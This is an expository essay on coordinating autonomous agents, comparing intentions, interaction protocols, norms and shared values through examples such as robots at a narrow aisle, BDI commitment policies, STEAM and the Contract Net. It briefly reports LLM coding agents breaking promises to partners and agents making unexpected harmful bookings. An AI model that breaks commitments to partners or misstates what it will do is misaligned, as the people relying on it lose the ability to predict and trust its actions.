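# Coordinating autonomous agents by norms, protocols and intentions, compared with shared values

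## What coordination asks of autonomous agents

In computer science, an agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. Several agents that share an environment form a multi-agent system, such as robots in one warehouse, self-driving cars on one road, or coding assistants working on the same software. Coordination is the problem of making their separate choices fit together. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) traces the research field to the distributed artificial intelligence of the 1980s. According to *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* (Wooldridge, 2026), the original metaphor was a team of experts working on a problem that none of them could solve alone. The subject later widened to everything that comes up when AI systems interact.

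Researchers commonly define coordination in two ways. Jennings, in *Coordination Techniques for Distributed Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as an agent's reasoning about its own actions and those it expects from others so that the community acts coherently. The doctoral thesis *Environment Centered Analysis and Design* focuses on the work rather than the agent, and defines coordination as managing the interdependencies between activities. The thesis also notes that many researchers had found no single coordination mechanism to be best in all environments, so a comparison of mechanisms has to examine where each one works and fails.

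### Interference, dependence and hidden reasoning

Agents in a shared environment interfere with each other. Two robots cannot stand on the same spot at once, and two coding agents that edit the same file can produce versions that no tool can merge automatically.

Agents also depend on each other, which is harder to notice. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, describe two agents that book a trip, one the flight and the other the hotel. If there is no flight on the last day and the first agent extends the stay, the second has to extend the hotel booking, and may have to change hotels if the preferred one is full. In software, the damage from a missed dependency can stay hidden for a while. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) gives the case of an agent that renames a field in an interface while another writes code using the old name. Each agent's work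 looks correct on its own and the two changes merge without conflict, so the fault appears only in the combined program.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse agents perform when they have to coordinate. It contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents must each add one feature to the same code. The features are compatible, since the researchers wrote a joint solution for every set, but they usually touch overlapping code. The agents could message each other at any time. Pairs that ran on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that did both features. Messages reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate. Agents broke promises to their partners and often had wrong expectations about what their partners would do. Stronger models have come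 out since these 2025 ones, so the 25% figure is probably out of date. The comparison with a single agent is more informative, because the model and the workload were the same on both sides.

Those wrong expectations point to a third difficulty, which is that agents cannot see each other's reasoning. An agent has to guess what the others will do, and sometimes nothing in the task helps it guess. For example, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists the side of the road to drive on among the things a self-driving car has to know. Left and right work equally well, provided that everyone picks the same side. A convention is one of several equally good ways of acting, and it works because everyone follows it. (Jennings uses the word differently, for the means by which agents monitor their commitments.) An agent cannot work out the convention by thinking harder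 about the task, because the task does not favour either option.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested whether agents whose decisions come from a large language model can coordinate without prior agreement. In one game, the first player sees either a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or leave it off. The second player sees only the light and has to name the animal, for 10 points if right and minus 10 if wrong. The first player can also give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, which guarantees a total of 5. The researchers had five language models write programs for both roles. The two halves of the same program averaged 9.75 points together, but halves from different models averaged −0.51, far below the guaranteed 5. In a game where the models chose their moves directly, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that nothing favoured either way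 of using the light, then chose "light on" for cat. GPT-5.2, in the other role, took "light on" to mean dog. Each had called its own choice the usual or natural one.

### Closed and open systems

A company that builds every robot in its warehouse has a closed system and can write the same convention into all of them. In an open system, agents built by different parties can join, and nobody controls how all of them are made. Public roads are an open system, since cars from Waymo, Tesla and Wayve may meet there without their makers having agreed on a convention.

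Who can fix a coordination problem depends on how open the society of agents is. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) reports an analysis by Davidsson and Johansson, according to which a more open society has to rely more on the agents' owners and designers for orderly behaviour, whereas in a more closed one the designer of the environment can ensure it. Openness also allows conflicting interests. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studies coding agents that act for independent people, called principals, whose requirements may contradict each other.

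Coordination can fail even in a closed system. Hayler and colleagues cite a 2024 video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. Giving way works well with human drivers who push ahead, but it produces a standstill when both cars do it.

Boella and colleagues object to central control, in which one dispatcher decides every move, because it gravely jeopardises the agents' autonomy. Autonomy is usually the reason for using agents, so the practical problem is to make the whole system efficient while each agent still decides for itself.

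### Four kinds of guidance

Designers have mostly tried to do this with four kinds of guidance.

An agent's *intentions* are the goals and plans it has committed to. If it sticks to them, other agents can plan around what it will do.

*Interaction protocols* specify which messages agents may exchange, and in what order or under what conditions. They do not specify how an agent reaches its decisions. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) is explicitly agnostic about this, except where a decision results in a message.

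*Norms* are rules about what certain agents must, may or must not do under given conditions. Boella and colleagues treat them as soft constraints, which agents can break, so the system needs a way to handle violations.

*Values* are abstract standards, such as safety or fairness, that apply across situations. Agents that share a value judge outcomes by the same standard, but each has to work out what that standard requires in each case. Values in this sense are unrelated to the "value functions" of reinforcement learning, which estimate the future reward an agent can expect from a given state.

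Guidance is tighter when it leaves fewer acceptable actions in a situation and less room for two agents to interpret it differently. Looser guidance is flexible. Guidance can be tight in one of these respects and flexible in the other. Robots will agree on what a speed limit of one metre per second means, even though it leaves each of them thousands of acceptable movements. An instruction to "do whatever is safest" may leave only one acceptable action, but two robots may disagree about which one it is. Protocols tend to be tight and values flexible, but guidance of the same type can vary. A norm that demands "reasonable care", for example, is about as flexible as a value.

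### Two robots at an aisle

In a constructed example, two warehouse robots, A and B, arrive at opposite ends of an aisle wide enough for only one. At each step, each robot either enters or waits, without knowing what the other will do. A joint action is the combination of what all agents do at one step, whether or not they intend to act together, so the two robots have four possible joint actions.

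| | B enters | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A enters** | collision | A passes |
| **A waits** | B passes | both lose a step |

If each robot enters with probability p, independently of the other, then exactly one passes with probability 2p(1 − p), both enter and collide with probability p², and neither enters and the step is lost with probability (1 − p)². At p = 1/2, these probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

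The chance that one robot passes in a single step is highest at p = 1/2. At p = 1/10 the robots collide only 1% of the time, but they lose the step 81% of the time, and the chance that one passes falls to 18%. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if N agents choose independently among K options from the same probability distribution, the chance that they all choose differently is at most (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K)…(1 − (N − 1)/K). With two agents and two options, this is 1/2. The bound holds for any language model and any shared prompt, so smarter robots would do no better if they were identical and nothing told them apart.

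Predicting the other robot does not solve this problem. If A concludes that B will wait, A enters. But B runs the same program and has the same information, so B concludes that A will wait, and enters too. Yuan and colleagues tested pairs of identical LLM agents on tasks where the two had to keep choosing different targets. With randomness switched off, the pairs never finished a task in time, even when one agent was labelled "Leader" and the other "Follower". Agents told to predict each other did better, although their predictions in these tasks were right only about 30% of the time. Agents told to derive a division of labour from the scene and then take the part that belonged to their role succeeded in 99% of runs. So a label can break the tie, but the agents also need a way to get from the label to an action.

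Hayler and colleagues tested a close counterpart of the aisle, a tunnel with a narrow middle where two agents have to swap ends. They counted a run as a failure if it took twenty steps or more. Programs from different models failed in 17% of runs, compared with 7% when both agents' halves came from one program. The margins of error are wide, so this gap is only suggestive. LLM agents that chose each move as they went failed at most 2% of the time when paired with copies of themselves. The tunnel is more forgiving than the aisle, though, because when both agents try to enter the narrow part, the game blocks the move and they can try again.

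We can compare mechanisms that might help the two robots by asking which joint actions each leaves open and what happens when something unforeseen occurs. A norm that the northbound robot goes first leaves one joint action out of four. A shared concern for safety rules out only the collision, which leaves three, including the one where both robots wait. If the northbound robot breaks down at the mouth of the aisle and the norm makes no exception for breakdowns, the southbound robot waits for as long as it obeys the norm. A robot that can weigh safety against delay has reason to go ahead once it sees that the other is not moving.

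Real agents show a similar tradeoff. Hayler and colleagues gave LLM agents a shared general principle of avoiding any action that depends on an arbitrary convention or an arbitrary split of roles. In the cat-and-dog game, failures between two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 53% to zero. In another game, where two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long, the principle raised the failure rate from 14% to 30% because each agent waited for the other to go first. The average score still improved from about −150 to −16, because the principle in effect replaced collapses, which lose 1,000 points, with waiting, which loses one point per step.

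### Why the comparison matters again

For a long time, agents' lack of judgment was the practical limit on multi-agent systems. Dignum and Dignum describe classical agents as controllable but limited: designers had to add all the intelligence by hand, so an agent could meet a situation for which it had no suitable knowledge. LLM agents can come up with a decision in any situation, but occasionally the decision is unexpected and harmful. They often lack the explicit structure of the older systems, such as stated goals and commitments, messages with fixed meanings, and written norms.

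Dignum and Dignum give the example of an agent that books flights to a conference. One time it picks a return flight after the last session. The next time, given the same request, it picks one on the morning of the final day because the ticket is on sale. In a multi-agent system, other agents may already have acted on the bad booking before anyone notices, and somebody then has to trace and undo those actions. Dignum and Dignum conclude that doing nothing is sometimes better than acting. They also point out that it is hard to separate out the considerations behind an LLM agent's decision, which makes it hard for other agents to form expectations about that agent. They propose starting from a classical agent and letting a language model fill in specific parts.

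This position paper reports no experiments, but the broken promises and wrong expectations in CooperBench are the kind of problem it describes. Developers now connect agents to tools and to one another through protocols such as MCP and A2A, but Sifakis argues that these provide channels for communication and don't determine what agents should communicate or why.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that the classical definition of a normative multi-agent system cannot apply to language models, because it presupposes agents whose inner mechanism somebody designed. That seems too strong, since the definition that Boella and colleagues gave in 2006 expressly assumes nothing about an agent's inner workings. It requires only that the norms are explicit and that the agent can decide whether to follow them. An operator can write such norms for LLM agents without understanding the model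 inside, but it is much harder to establish in advance that the agents will follow them.

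## How belief-desire-intention agents commit to plans and to teammates

According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, an intention makes an agent more predictable because it settles a question that the agent would otherwise keep reopening. Someone who wants both to see a film tonight and to finish a report could keep comparing the two all afternoon. Once she intends to finish the report, she stops comparing and works out how to finish it. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on his essay collection *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman holds that people need a special reason to give up a plan they have adopted. Plans usually start out sketchy, and people have to fill in the details when the time comes. They also have to be able to carry out all their plans together, given what they believe.

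*The Stability of Intentions* describes two ways that intentions affect later reasoning. They raise new problems, such as how to get a report printed, and they provide a "filter of admissibility" on the options for solving them. *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this into a design for artificial agents with limited time and computing power. In this design, a major role of an agent's plans is to limit how much further reasoning it has to do.

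### The control loop

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores its beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe them as the agent's informational, motivational and deliberative states: what it takes to be true, what it would like to bring about, and what it has decided to do. Although the terms are psychological, in a typical program the beliefs are entries in a database and an intention is a plan that has started to run.

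The agent repeats a cycle of about six steps, though systems differ in the details. Suppose a warehouse robot is carrying a box to the east dock.

1. It updates its beliefs from sensors and messages, for example by recording that aisle 4 is clear.
2. It generates options. It could continue the delivery, recharge at the west wall or pick up a second box.
3. It filters the options against its current intentions. The trip to the west wall conflicts with the delivery, so the robot spends no time evaluating it. An override can let an urgent option through, such as recharging when the battery is almost empty.
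4. It chooses a plan for what remains, usually from a library that a programmer wrote in advance.
5. It executes the next step of that plan.
6. It reconsiders, dropping intentions that it has achieved or now believes impossible, and returns to step 1.

AgentSpeak, a programming language that Rao introduced in 1996, has a compact notation for the plans in the library. One of the robot's plans might look like this:

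```
+!deliver(Box)
    : carrying(Box) & clear(aisle4)
    <- !cross(aisle4);
       !reach(east_dock);
       unload(Box).
```

The first line is the trigger. The plus sign stands for something new and the exclamation mark for a goal, so the robot considers this plan when it acquires the goal of delivering a box. "Box" is capitalized because it is a variable that can stand for any box. The second line is the context condition, which lets the robot use the plan only if it believes that it is carrying the box and that aisle 4 is clear. The arrow in the third line opens the body of the plan. Crossing the aisle, in the third line, and reaching the dock, in the fourth, are themselves goals, so the robot will look for another plan when it reaches each of these steps. The last line has no exclamation mark because unloading is an action that the robot can perform directly.

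The plan is a sketch in Bratman's sense, and the robot fills it in as it goes. The robot checks the context condition when it selects the plan. If another robot enters aisle 4 a moment later, the first robot has already adopted the delivery as an intention and needs a policy for deciding whether to keep it.

### When to give up an intention

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, define three such policies in a logic where time has one past and a branching future. Something is "inevitable" if it holds on every branch and "optional" if it holds on at least one. The policies differ in when the agent may drop its intention to bring about some condition φ, such as the box being at the dock.

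| Commitment | The agent keeps the intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes φ |
| Single-minded | it believes φ, or no longer believes that φ is possible |
| Open-minded | it believes φ, or no longer has φ as a goal |

The axiom for blind commitment is

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U BEL(φ) )

where ◇φ means that φ holds at some point and U means "until". For single-minded commitment, the condition after U becomes BEL(φ) or not BEL(optional ◇φ). For open-minded commitment, it becomes BEL(φ) or not GOAL(optional ◇φ).

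If fallen pallets block every route to the dock, a blindly committed robot keeps trying, while a single-minded one gives up once it realises there is no way through. If the customer cancels the order while the routes are still open, only the open-minded robot can drop the delivery. The open-minded robot also gives up when the routes are blocked, because Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that its goals are achievable. They are particularly interested in a mixed policy, in which the agent is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means it has chosen.

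Rao and Georgeff also prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded. The commitment axiom makes the agent keep its intention until it has that belief, and another axiom rules out intentions that last forever. The theorem guarantees real success only for agents whose beliefs are true. If the task is impossible, an agent that satisfies the axioms must come to believe falsely that it has succeeded. Rao and Georgeff say that such theorems are less useful than one would like, since for the other two policies they depend on conditions that the agent cannot control.

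These definitions don't specify how often an agent should check whether its intentions still make sense. Checking takes time, and the world can change meanwhile. In 1991, Kinny and Georgeff studied this tradeoff in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent moves tiles into holes while objects appear and disappear. A "cautious" agent reconsiders its intentions at every opportunity, while a "bold" agent finishes its current plan first. Their experiments showed that commitment can be an effective strategy.

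In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack replicated and extended this work in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to manage fuel and earned more for matching the shapes of tiles and holes. The experiment ran 51 trials for each combination of 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, and an agent took one tick to move one unit of distance. The most committed agent outscored the least committed one at every rate of change. The difference was clearest at a middling rate of change (t = 7.0) and was not statistically significant in the slowest world (t = 1.1) or the fastest (t = 0.7).

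Pollack explains the rise and fall by two opposing effects. In a slow world, an agent has enough time to think about every option, so skipping some of them saves little. As the world speeds up, the time saved matters more, but the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so it loses more when it ignores a good opportunity. In the fastest world, both agents scored very poorly whatever they did. Pollack also found that extra commitment stopped helping beyond a certain point. With only one agent in the grid, the whole benefit came from spending less time deliberating. In a multi-agent system, commitment can also make an agent easier to predict, a benefit these experiments did not measure.

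### Why private intentions do not make a team

An agent's private intentions do not cover everything that matters to others. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, someone who intends to have a tooth filled and believes it will hurt does not thereby intend the pain. This is sensible, but it also means that a robot can intend to cross an aisle, know that this will delay three other robots, and have no intention concerning them.

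Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrast ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic act at the same time and follow the same signs, but they are not a team. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, use an example to show that a convoy takes more than individual intentions that both drivers know about. A leads the way until B knows how to get home. Each intends to play this part, and each knows that the other does. If A then realises that he doesn't know where B lives, his intention is pointless and he is free to speed off. If B recognises the road, he has what he wanted and may pull over to enjoy the scenery.

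The arrangement is fragile even if neither happens. If B stops because of car trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B can foresee this and may be afraid to stop. Two considerate drivers can therefore fail because each has to allow for the other misreading the situation.

Levesque and colleagues' solution is a joint commitment. Two agents are jointly committed to a goal p if the following holds:

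- They mutually believe that p is not yet true. Mutual belief means that each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on.
- They mutually believe that both want p to come true.
- Until they mutually believe that p is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant, they mutually believe that each has p as at least a *weak goal*.

An agent has a weak goal to achieve p if it either still pursues p or has privately discovered that p is achieved or impossible and now aims to make this mutually known. Like any rational agent, it stops working on p after such a discovery, but it must still tell its partner. Later versions of the theory extend this duty to the discovery that p has become irrelevant. A joint intention is a joint commitment to perform an action together, with both agents mutually believing throughout that they are doing it.

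The duty to tell explains why teammates communicate even when the plan doesn't call for it. Levesque and colleagues also use it to explain why contracts normally name concrete deliverables, since a party has to show that it has done its part. A joint commitment consists of the agents' own beliefs and goals, unlike a social commitment, which one agent owes another and which outsiders can track through the messages exchanged.

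The two robots at the aisle both intend to get through, and neither intention is a better reason to enter than the other, so private intentions don't determine who goes first. A joint intention that both get through doesn't determine the order either, but it helps if the robot that should go first breaks down. A bare norm would keep the other robot waiting, whereas a joint intention requires the stalled robot to report that it can no longer go first, so the other can stop waiting.

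This works only if the stalled robot can still send messages. Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that agents can always reach mutual belief. This is a strong assumption over an unreliable radio link, because the sender does not know whether its message arrived, the receiver does not know whether its acknowledgement arrived, and so on.

### Agreeing on a way to do it

*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) offers a different model, SharedPlans, which specifies in more detail how a team reaches its goal. In the main example, Kate and Dan make dinner. Kate prepares the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make the dessert together. They don't need to know all the details of each other's dishes, but they cannot both use the same pan at the same time. They both have to know how they are going to make the dessert.

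In this model, a group has a collaborative plan when its members mutually believe in a recipe, a set of smaller actions that together make up the larger one. They must also intend that the group action gets done and that their partners succeed with their parts, and each part must have its own individual or shared plan. Kate cannot intend *to* make Dan's lasagna, since that is Dan's job, but she can intend *that* Dan succeeds, which gives her a reason to leave the pan free. The plan may be incomplete at first. For example, Kate may have decided to make mushroom puffs before finding out how.

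The two robots lacked a recipe. If both accept "northbound first, then southbound", they know who enters first, but "southbound first" would work equally well. Grosz and Kraus require the group to have some process for deciding on a recipe, but their definition of a collaborative plan does not determine which of two equally good recipes to use. The robots still need a leader, a negotiation or a convention to pick one.

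### STEAM

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes STEAM, a system Tambe built in the 1990s to apply these theories. Tambe had built teams of simulated helicopter pilots for military training. In the first version, programmers wrote a specific coordination plan for each situation, such as a scout telling the others that it had finished scouting. This worked for two or three pilots, but with more pilots and more complex missions, the teams failed in ways nobody had planned for. One commander broke off a fight and flew home alone, leaving the rest of its company at the battle position. Another time, a scout crashed into a hillside and the others waited indefinitely for its report.

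STEAM replaced these special cases with general rules about teamwork. Programmers mark an activity such as "engage the enemy" as belonging to the team. Before starting it, the members exchange requests and confirmations until they have a joint intention, and the leader repeats the request if an answer is late. To end it, they have to reach mutual belief that it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, so a commander can no longer leave without telling anyone. STEAM also uses the idea from SharedPlans that the team has to agree on each step towards its goal. Tambe credits Jennings with the observation that teammates who share only the goal may choose paths that cancel each other out.

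A duty to report is not enough, because a crashed scout cannot report. STEAM therefore also records how the team's activity depends on each member. Waiting for a scouting report, for example, requires a scout and somebody who waits. If the others can tell that the scout is gone, they infer that the activity has become impossible and either reassign the role or return to base.

Telling teammates everything would use a lot of resources, and in hostile territory it would be risky. STEAM agents weigh the drawbacks of sending a message against the chance that teammates don't already know its content and the damage that could follow if they don't. Tambe compared a team using this policy with one that always communicated and one that rarely did. In the first test, four helicopters flew the same mission under six conditions, with changes such as poor visibility or greater drawbacks to communicating.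 The selective team and the team that always communicated both completed the mission every time, but the latter needed 10 to 20 times as many messages, and its simulation could not run in real time with more than six pilots. The team that rarely communicated got stuck on the way to the battle position even under normal conditions.

In a separate transport mission, however, the nearly silent team succeeded with just one or two messages. Tambe takes this as a sign that even the selective team was sending more messages than it needed. The nearly silent team failed only when Tambe changed the scenario so that some helicopters arrived late.

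STEAM has 283 rules. Tambe wrote them for helicopter attack missions and reused all of them for helicopter transport missions without adding any coordination rules. Both kinds of mission ran on the same simulator, so this reuse is weaker evidence of generality than it looks. A simulated football team for the RoboCup tournament used only 110 of the rules, or 38%. Its players were poor at recognising what others were doing, including when a teammate had failed, so many of the rules for monitoring teammates were of no use to them.

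The general rules also made the pilots easier to change. Military experts asked that the company evade enemy vehicles on its route instead of flying over them. The programmers added one condition under which the flight plan counted as impossible, and wrote the evasive manoeuvres. STEAM then had the company abandon the flight plan together, even if only one pilot had seen the enemy.

### Where the desires come from

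The loop filters options and executes plans, but it does not determine why the robot wants to deliver boxes or why it should prefer one acceptable plan to another. In practice, programmers decide this, often by ordering the plans in a file or by optimising for time or cost, as Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues point out in *No Pizza for You*. This can be good enough for an agent with one type of task. But a companion robot for an elderly person deals with meals, exercise and medication, and a separate ordering for each would not make its decisions consistent across all three.

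Cranefield and colleagues propose that values, which apply across situations, can fill this gap. Their example is a robot that chooses a meal. The abstract values of its user lead to more concrete ones, such as protecting the user's health, and these lead to goals, such as serving a healthy meal. The programmer annotates each plan with its effect on four values: following the user's desire, health, wealth and sustainability. The robot then looks for the combination of plans that minimises

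Σ sal(v, g) × (max{T(v) − S(v), 0})²

summed over all values v. Here, S(v) is how well the value is satisfied, T(v) is its target, and sal(v, g) is how much it matters for the goal g. Squaring makes one large shortfall worse than several small ones, and satisfaction above the target earns nothing. Satisfaction also decays over time, so a value that the robot has neglected becomes more urgent.

In one of their cases, all targets are 100, the four values matter equally, and the current levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. The table shows the effects of the four meals and the formula's sum for each.

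| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Multinational's pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |

The frozen meal has the lowest sum, but Cranefield and colleagues report the local pizza as the best choice in this case, which does not follow from the formula as they print it. The frozen meal does better on health, wealth and sustainability, and the pizza's only advantage is on desire, which is already above its target. Other results fit the annotations, such as choosing toast when saving money overrides everything else. The mechanism is clear and fast, and a standard solver takes about a quarter of a second, but the worked example is poor evidence that it makes the choices its designers expect.

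This only partly answers the objection. The values help the robot choose among plans for a goal it already has, and they give a reason for goals such as serving a healthy meal. They do not generate new top-level goals while the robot is running, and somebody still has to supply the values, targets and annotations. Cranefield and colleagues leave decisions that involve several agents to future work. Those would be harder, because an observer would need to know both the robot's values and how satisfied each one currently is to predict its choice.

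### Combining BDI with language models

BDI remains a common way of thinking about agents, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes it among its views of what an AI agent is. Recent work combines BDI with language models in two main ways.

One approach is to build BDI structure around the language model. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) treats an LLM agent's memory and picture of the world as its beliefs, and its structured plans, queued tool calls and workflows as its intentions. The model may generate candidate beliefs and plans, but the surrounding program uses explicit rules to decide which to adopt. An adoption filter can require a feasibility check or a person's approval before a goal becomes an intention. The program then carries out the steps in order unless something triggers reconsideration, such as new evidence or a failed precondition. It also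 needs a policy on how often to replan, which is the same choice as the one between bold and cautious agents.

This would help with Dignum and Dignum's example of an agent that picks a different return flight each time it gets the same request. The model's first suggestion might still vary. But once the program has adopted a return date and told the hotel agent, it would not change the date for a cheaper ticket unless the rule for reconsidering allowed it.

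The other approach keeps the BDI loop and uses language models inside it. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, in which people write the plans in ordinary language. A classical agent compares a context condition such as clear(aisle4) with its stored beliefs symbol by symbol. NatBDI instead uses a model trained to determine whether one sentence follows from another. If the robot believes that "a pallet is sticking out into aisle 4", the model has to determine whether the aisle is clear. This saves programmers from anticipating every description, but it makes conditions open to interpretation again, and two robots with different models may reach different conclusions about the same pallet.

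Agents also need to understand each other's stated intentions. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) offers a formal vocabulary for mental states that both language models and logic-based BDI systems could use. This could help in open systems, where the two kinds of agent may meet.

These designs do not establish that LLM agents with BDI structure coordinate better, but the idea is plausible, given that the coding agents in CooperBench often broke promises to their partners. *Contemporary Agent Technology* raises the question of whether a language model can really believe or desire anything or only simulates it. Coordination depends more on whether the recorded intention controls what the agent does next. If an agent writes "I will not touch the parser" into its memory and then asks the model afresh for each action, the model can still edit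 the parser. A program can enforce the promise by blocking those edits until the agent has told its partner about a change of plan. However, it can enforce only promises that it can check, which rules out one like "I will keep the parser easy to read".

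## What interaction protocols fix and what they leave to the agent

Agents can coordinate without knowing each other's plans if they follow an interaction protocol, which restricts their messages but not their reasoning. The Contract Net, one of the oldest such protocols, illustrates how much is left to the agents.

### Three trucks and a parcel

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how a computer with a task can find a suitable idle computer without a central dispatcher. The method imitates business contracts. The computer with the task acts as manager and announces the task, other computers submit bids, and the manager awards the contract to one or more bidders. Any computer can be a manager or a contractor. A contractor can also split its task and announce the parts, becoming their manager.

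In a constructed example, a depot has to get a 40 kg parcel to the harbour by 17:00, and three trucks are on the road.

1. **Announcement.** The depot briefly describes the task, states who may bid (trucks with 40 kg of free capacity), lists what a bid must contain (a price and an arrival time) and sets a deadline for bids (10:00).
2. **Bids.** Each truck that meets the condition may answer with a price and an arrival time.
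3. **Award.** The depot chooses a truck and sends it the details it needs to start, such as the exact address.
4. **Report.** The truck tells the depot that it has delivered the parcel.

| Truck | How it sets its price | Price | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 km detour at €0.50 per km | €7 | 16:30 |
| 2 | 6 km detour at €0.50 per km, plus €5 because it might miss its next pickup | €8 | 14:00 |
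| 3 | Flat fee from a price list | €10 | 15:00 |

The protocol fixes the order of the messages but leaves pricing to each truck. Truck 3 could replace its price list with a language model without the depot or the other trucks having to change anything. The depot is also free to take the lowest price, in which case truck 1 wins, or to pay a euro more for the earliest arrival. The protocol does not guarantee an efficient result. Truck 2 would have driven less than half as far as truck 1, but it lost on price because it allowed for a risk that truck 1 may have ignored.

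Smith's Contract Net deliberately leaves the programmer to supply the procedures for ranking announcements, deciding whether to bid now or wait for something better, and judging whether a bid is good enough. In Smith's main example, a simulated network for tracking vehicles, the managers looked for sensors spread across their area, while each sensor looked for the nearest manager. Each side could apply its own standard because a contract needs the consent of both. Smith also considered attaching a priority number to each task but found this insufficient in general, because it assumes that all the computers agree on what makes a task important. The Contract Net can therefore coordinate agents that do not share values.

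The original protocol also covers some ways a negotiation can go wrong. If nobody bids, the depot cannot tell whether the trucks are full, are unsuitable or have better offers. It can then ask the trucks to answer immediately with "busy", "ineligible" or "low ranking", and either wait or relax its conditions. If the winning truck breaks down, the depot can detect this and announce the parcel again.

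Bids are binding, so a truck that bids on two parcels may win both and has to deliver them one after the other. Smith considered letting contractors refuse an award, but this takes at least one extra message per contract. Allowing each computer only one open bid would leave it idle while it waited to hear whether it had won. Queuing the awarded tasks is a sensible compromise when the computers all work for the same owner. But trucks from rival companies could bid on every parcel and then deliver only the profitable ones, and the 1980 protocol has no penalty for this. A truck's obligations after it bids depend on what a bid means, and the order of the messages does not determine that.

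### Meaning as a state of mind

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, was the first widely used attempt to standardise what agents' messages mean. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a research programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. KQML builds on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of speech acts, that people do things by speaking, as when someone makes a promise by saying "I promise". A KQML message therefore has a type, such as "tell", as well as its content. FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, later produced a successor with types such as "inform" and "request". The receiver can tell from the type whether "the gate is open" is news or something the sender wants done.

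FIPA defined its message types by the sender's beliefs and intentions, the same terms used to describe a BDI agent. If truck 1 informs the depot that it will arrive at 16:30, it must believe this and intend the depot to believe it too. According to *Agentic AI Needs Interaction-Oriented Programming* (Chopra and Singh, 2025), a promise in this system means that the speaker intends to do what it promises.

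Singh objected in 1998 that nobody can check such conditions. Suppose truck 1 arrives at 18:00. It violated the standard only if it did not believe its own estimate when it sent the message, and the depot cannot inspect the truck's software. Even an engineer with access to the code might not be able to tell what the truck believed, because many programs contain nothing labelled as a belief. Two programs that do store identical lists of beliefs can still behave differently. The standard therefore cannot help establish which agent is at fault when agents from different makers are in dispute, although a standard should do so.

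*A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (Singh, 1999) concludes that defining messages by agents' mental states does not suit most multi-agent applications, because the agents are autonomous and come from different builders. The argument is weaker for a closed system, whose owner can inspect the agents' beliefs, and stronger for LLM agents, whose beliefs are harder to identify than entries in a database.

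The definitions could also be too strict for ordinary conversation. The language on which FIPA based its standard allowed an agent to inform another of something only if it thought the other did not already believe it. Under that rule, Truck 1 could not have closed a negotiation by repeating the price both sides had just agreed on.

### The life of a commitment

Singh instead defines a message by its public effect on what the agents owe each other. A social commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition and something the debtor must do once the condition holds. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2020) gives the example of a buyer who accepts a seller's offer and thereby commits to paying if the seller delivers. The seller has three days to deliver, and the buyer then has three days to pay. One such purchase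 might go as follows.

| Day | Event | State of the buyer's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The buyer accepts the offer | *Created*: the buyer must pay if the seller delivers by day 3 |
| 2 | The seller delivers | *Detached*: the condition holds, so the buyer must pay by day 5 |
| 4 | The buyer pays | *Discharged* |

If day 5 passes without payment, the buyer has *violated* the commitment. If the seller fails to deliver by day 3, the commitment lapses and the buyer owes nothing. Anyone with a record of the messages can work out the commitment's state without knowing whether the buyer ever intended to pay. The buyer remains free to pay on any day up to the deadline and to raise the money however it likes.

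An agent can also make a commitment that takes effect when another one fails. In Chopra and Singh's example of an online purchase, the seller commits to shipping the goods once it receives payment, and to refunding the buyer if it does not ship them. If the seller does neither, sanctions are appropriate, but commitments do not supply them by themselves.

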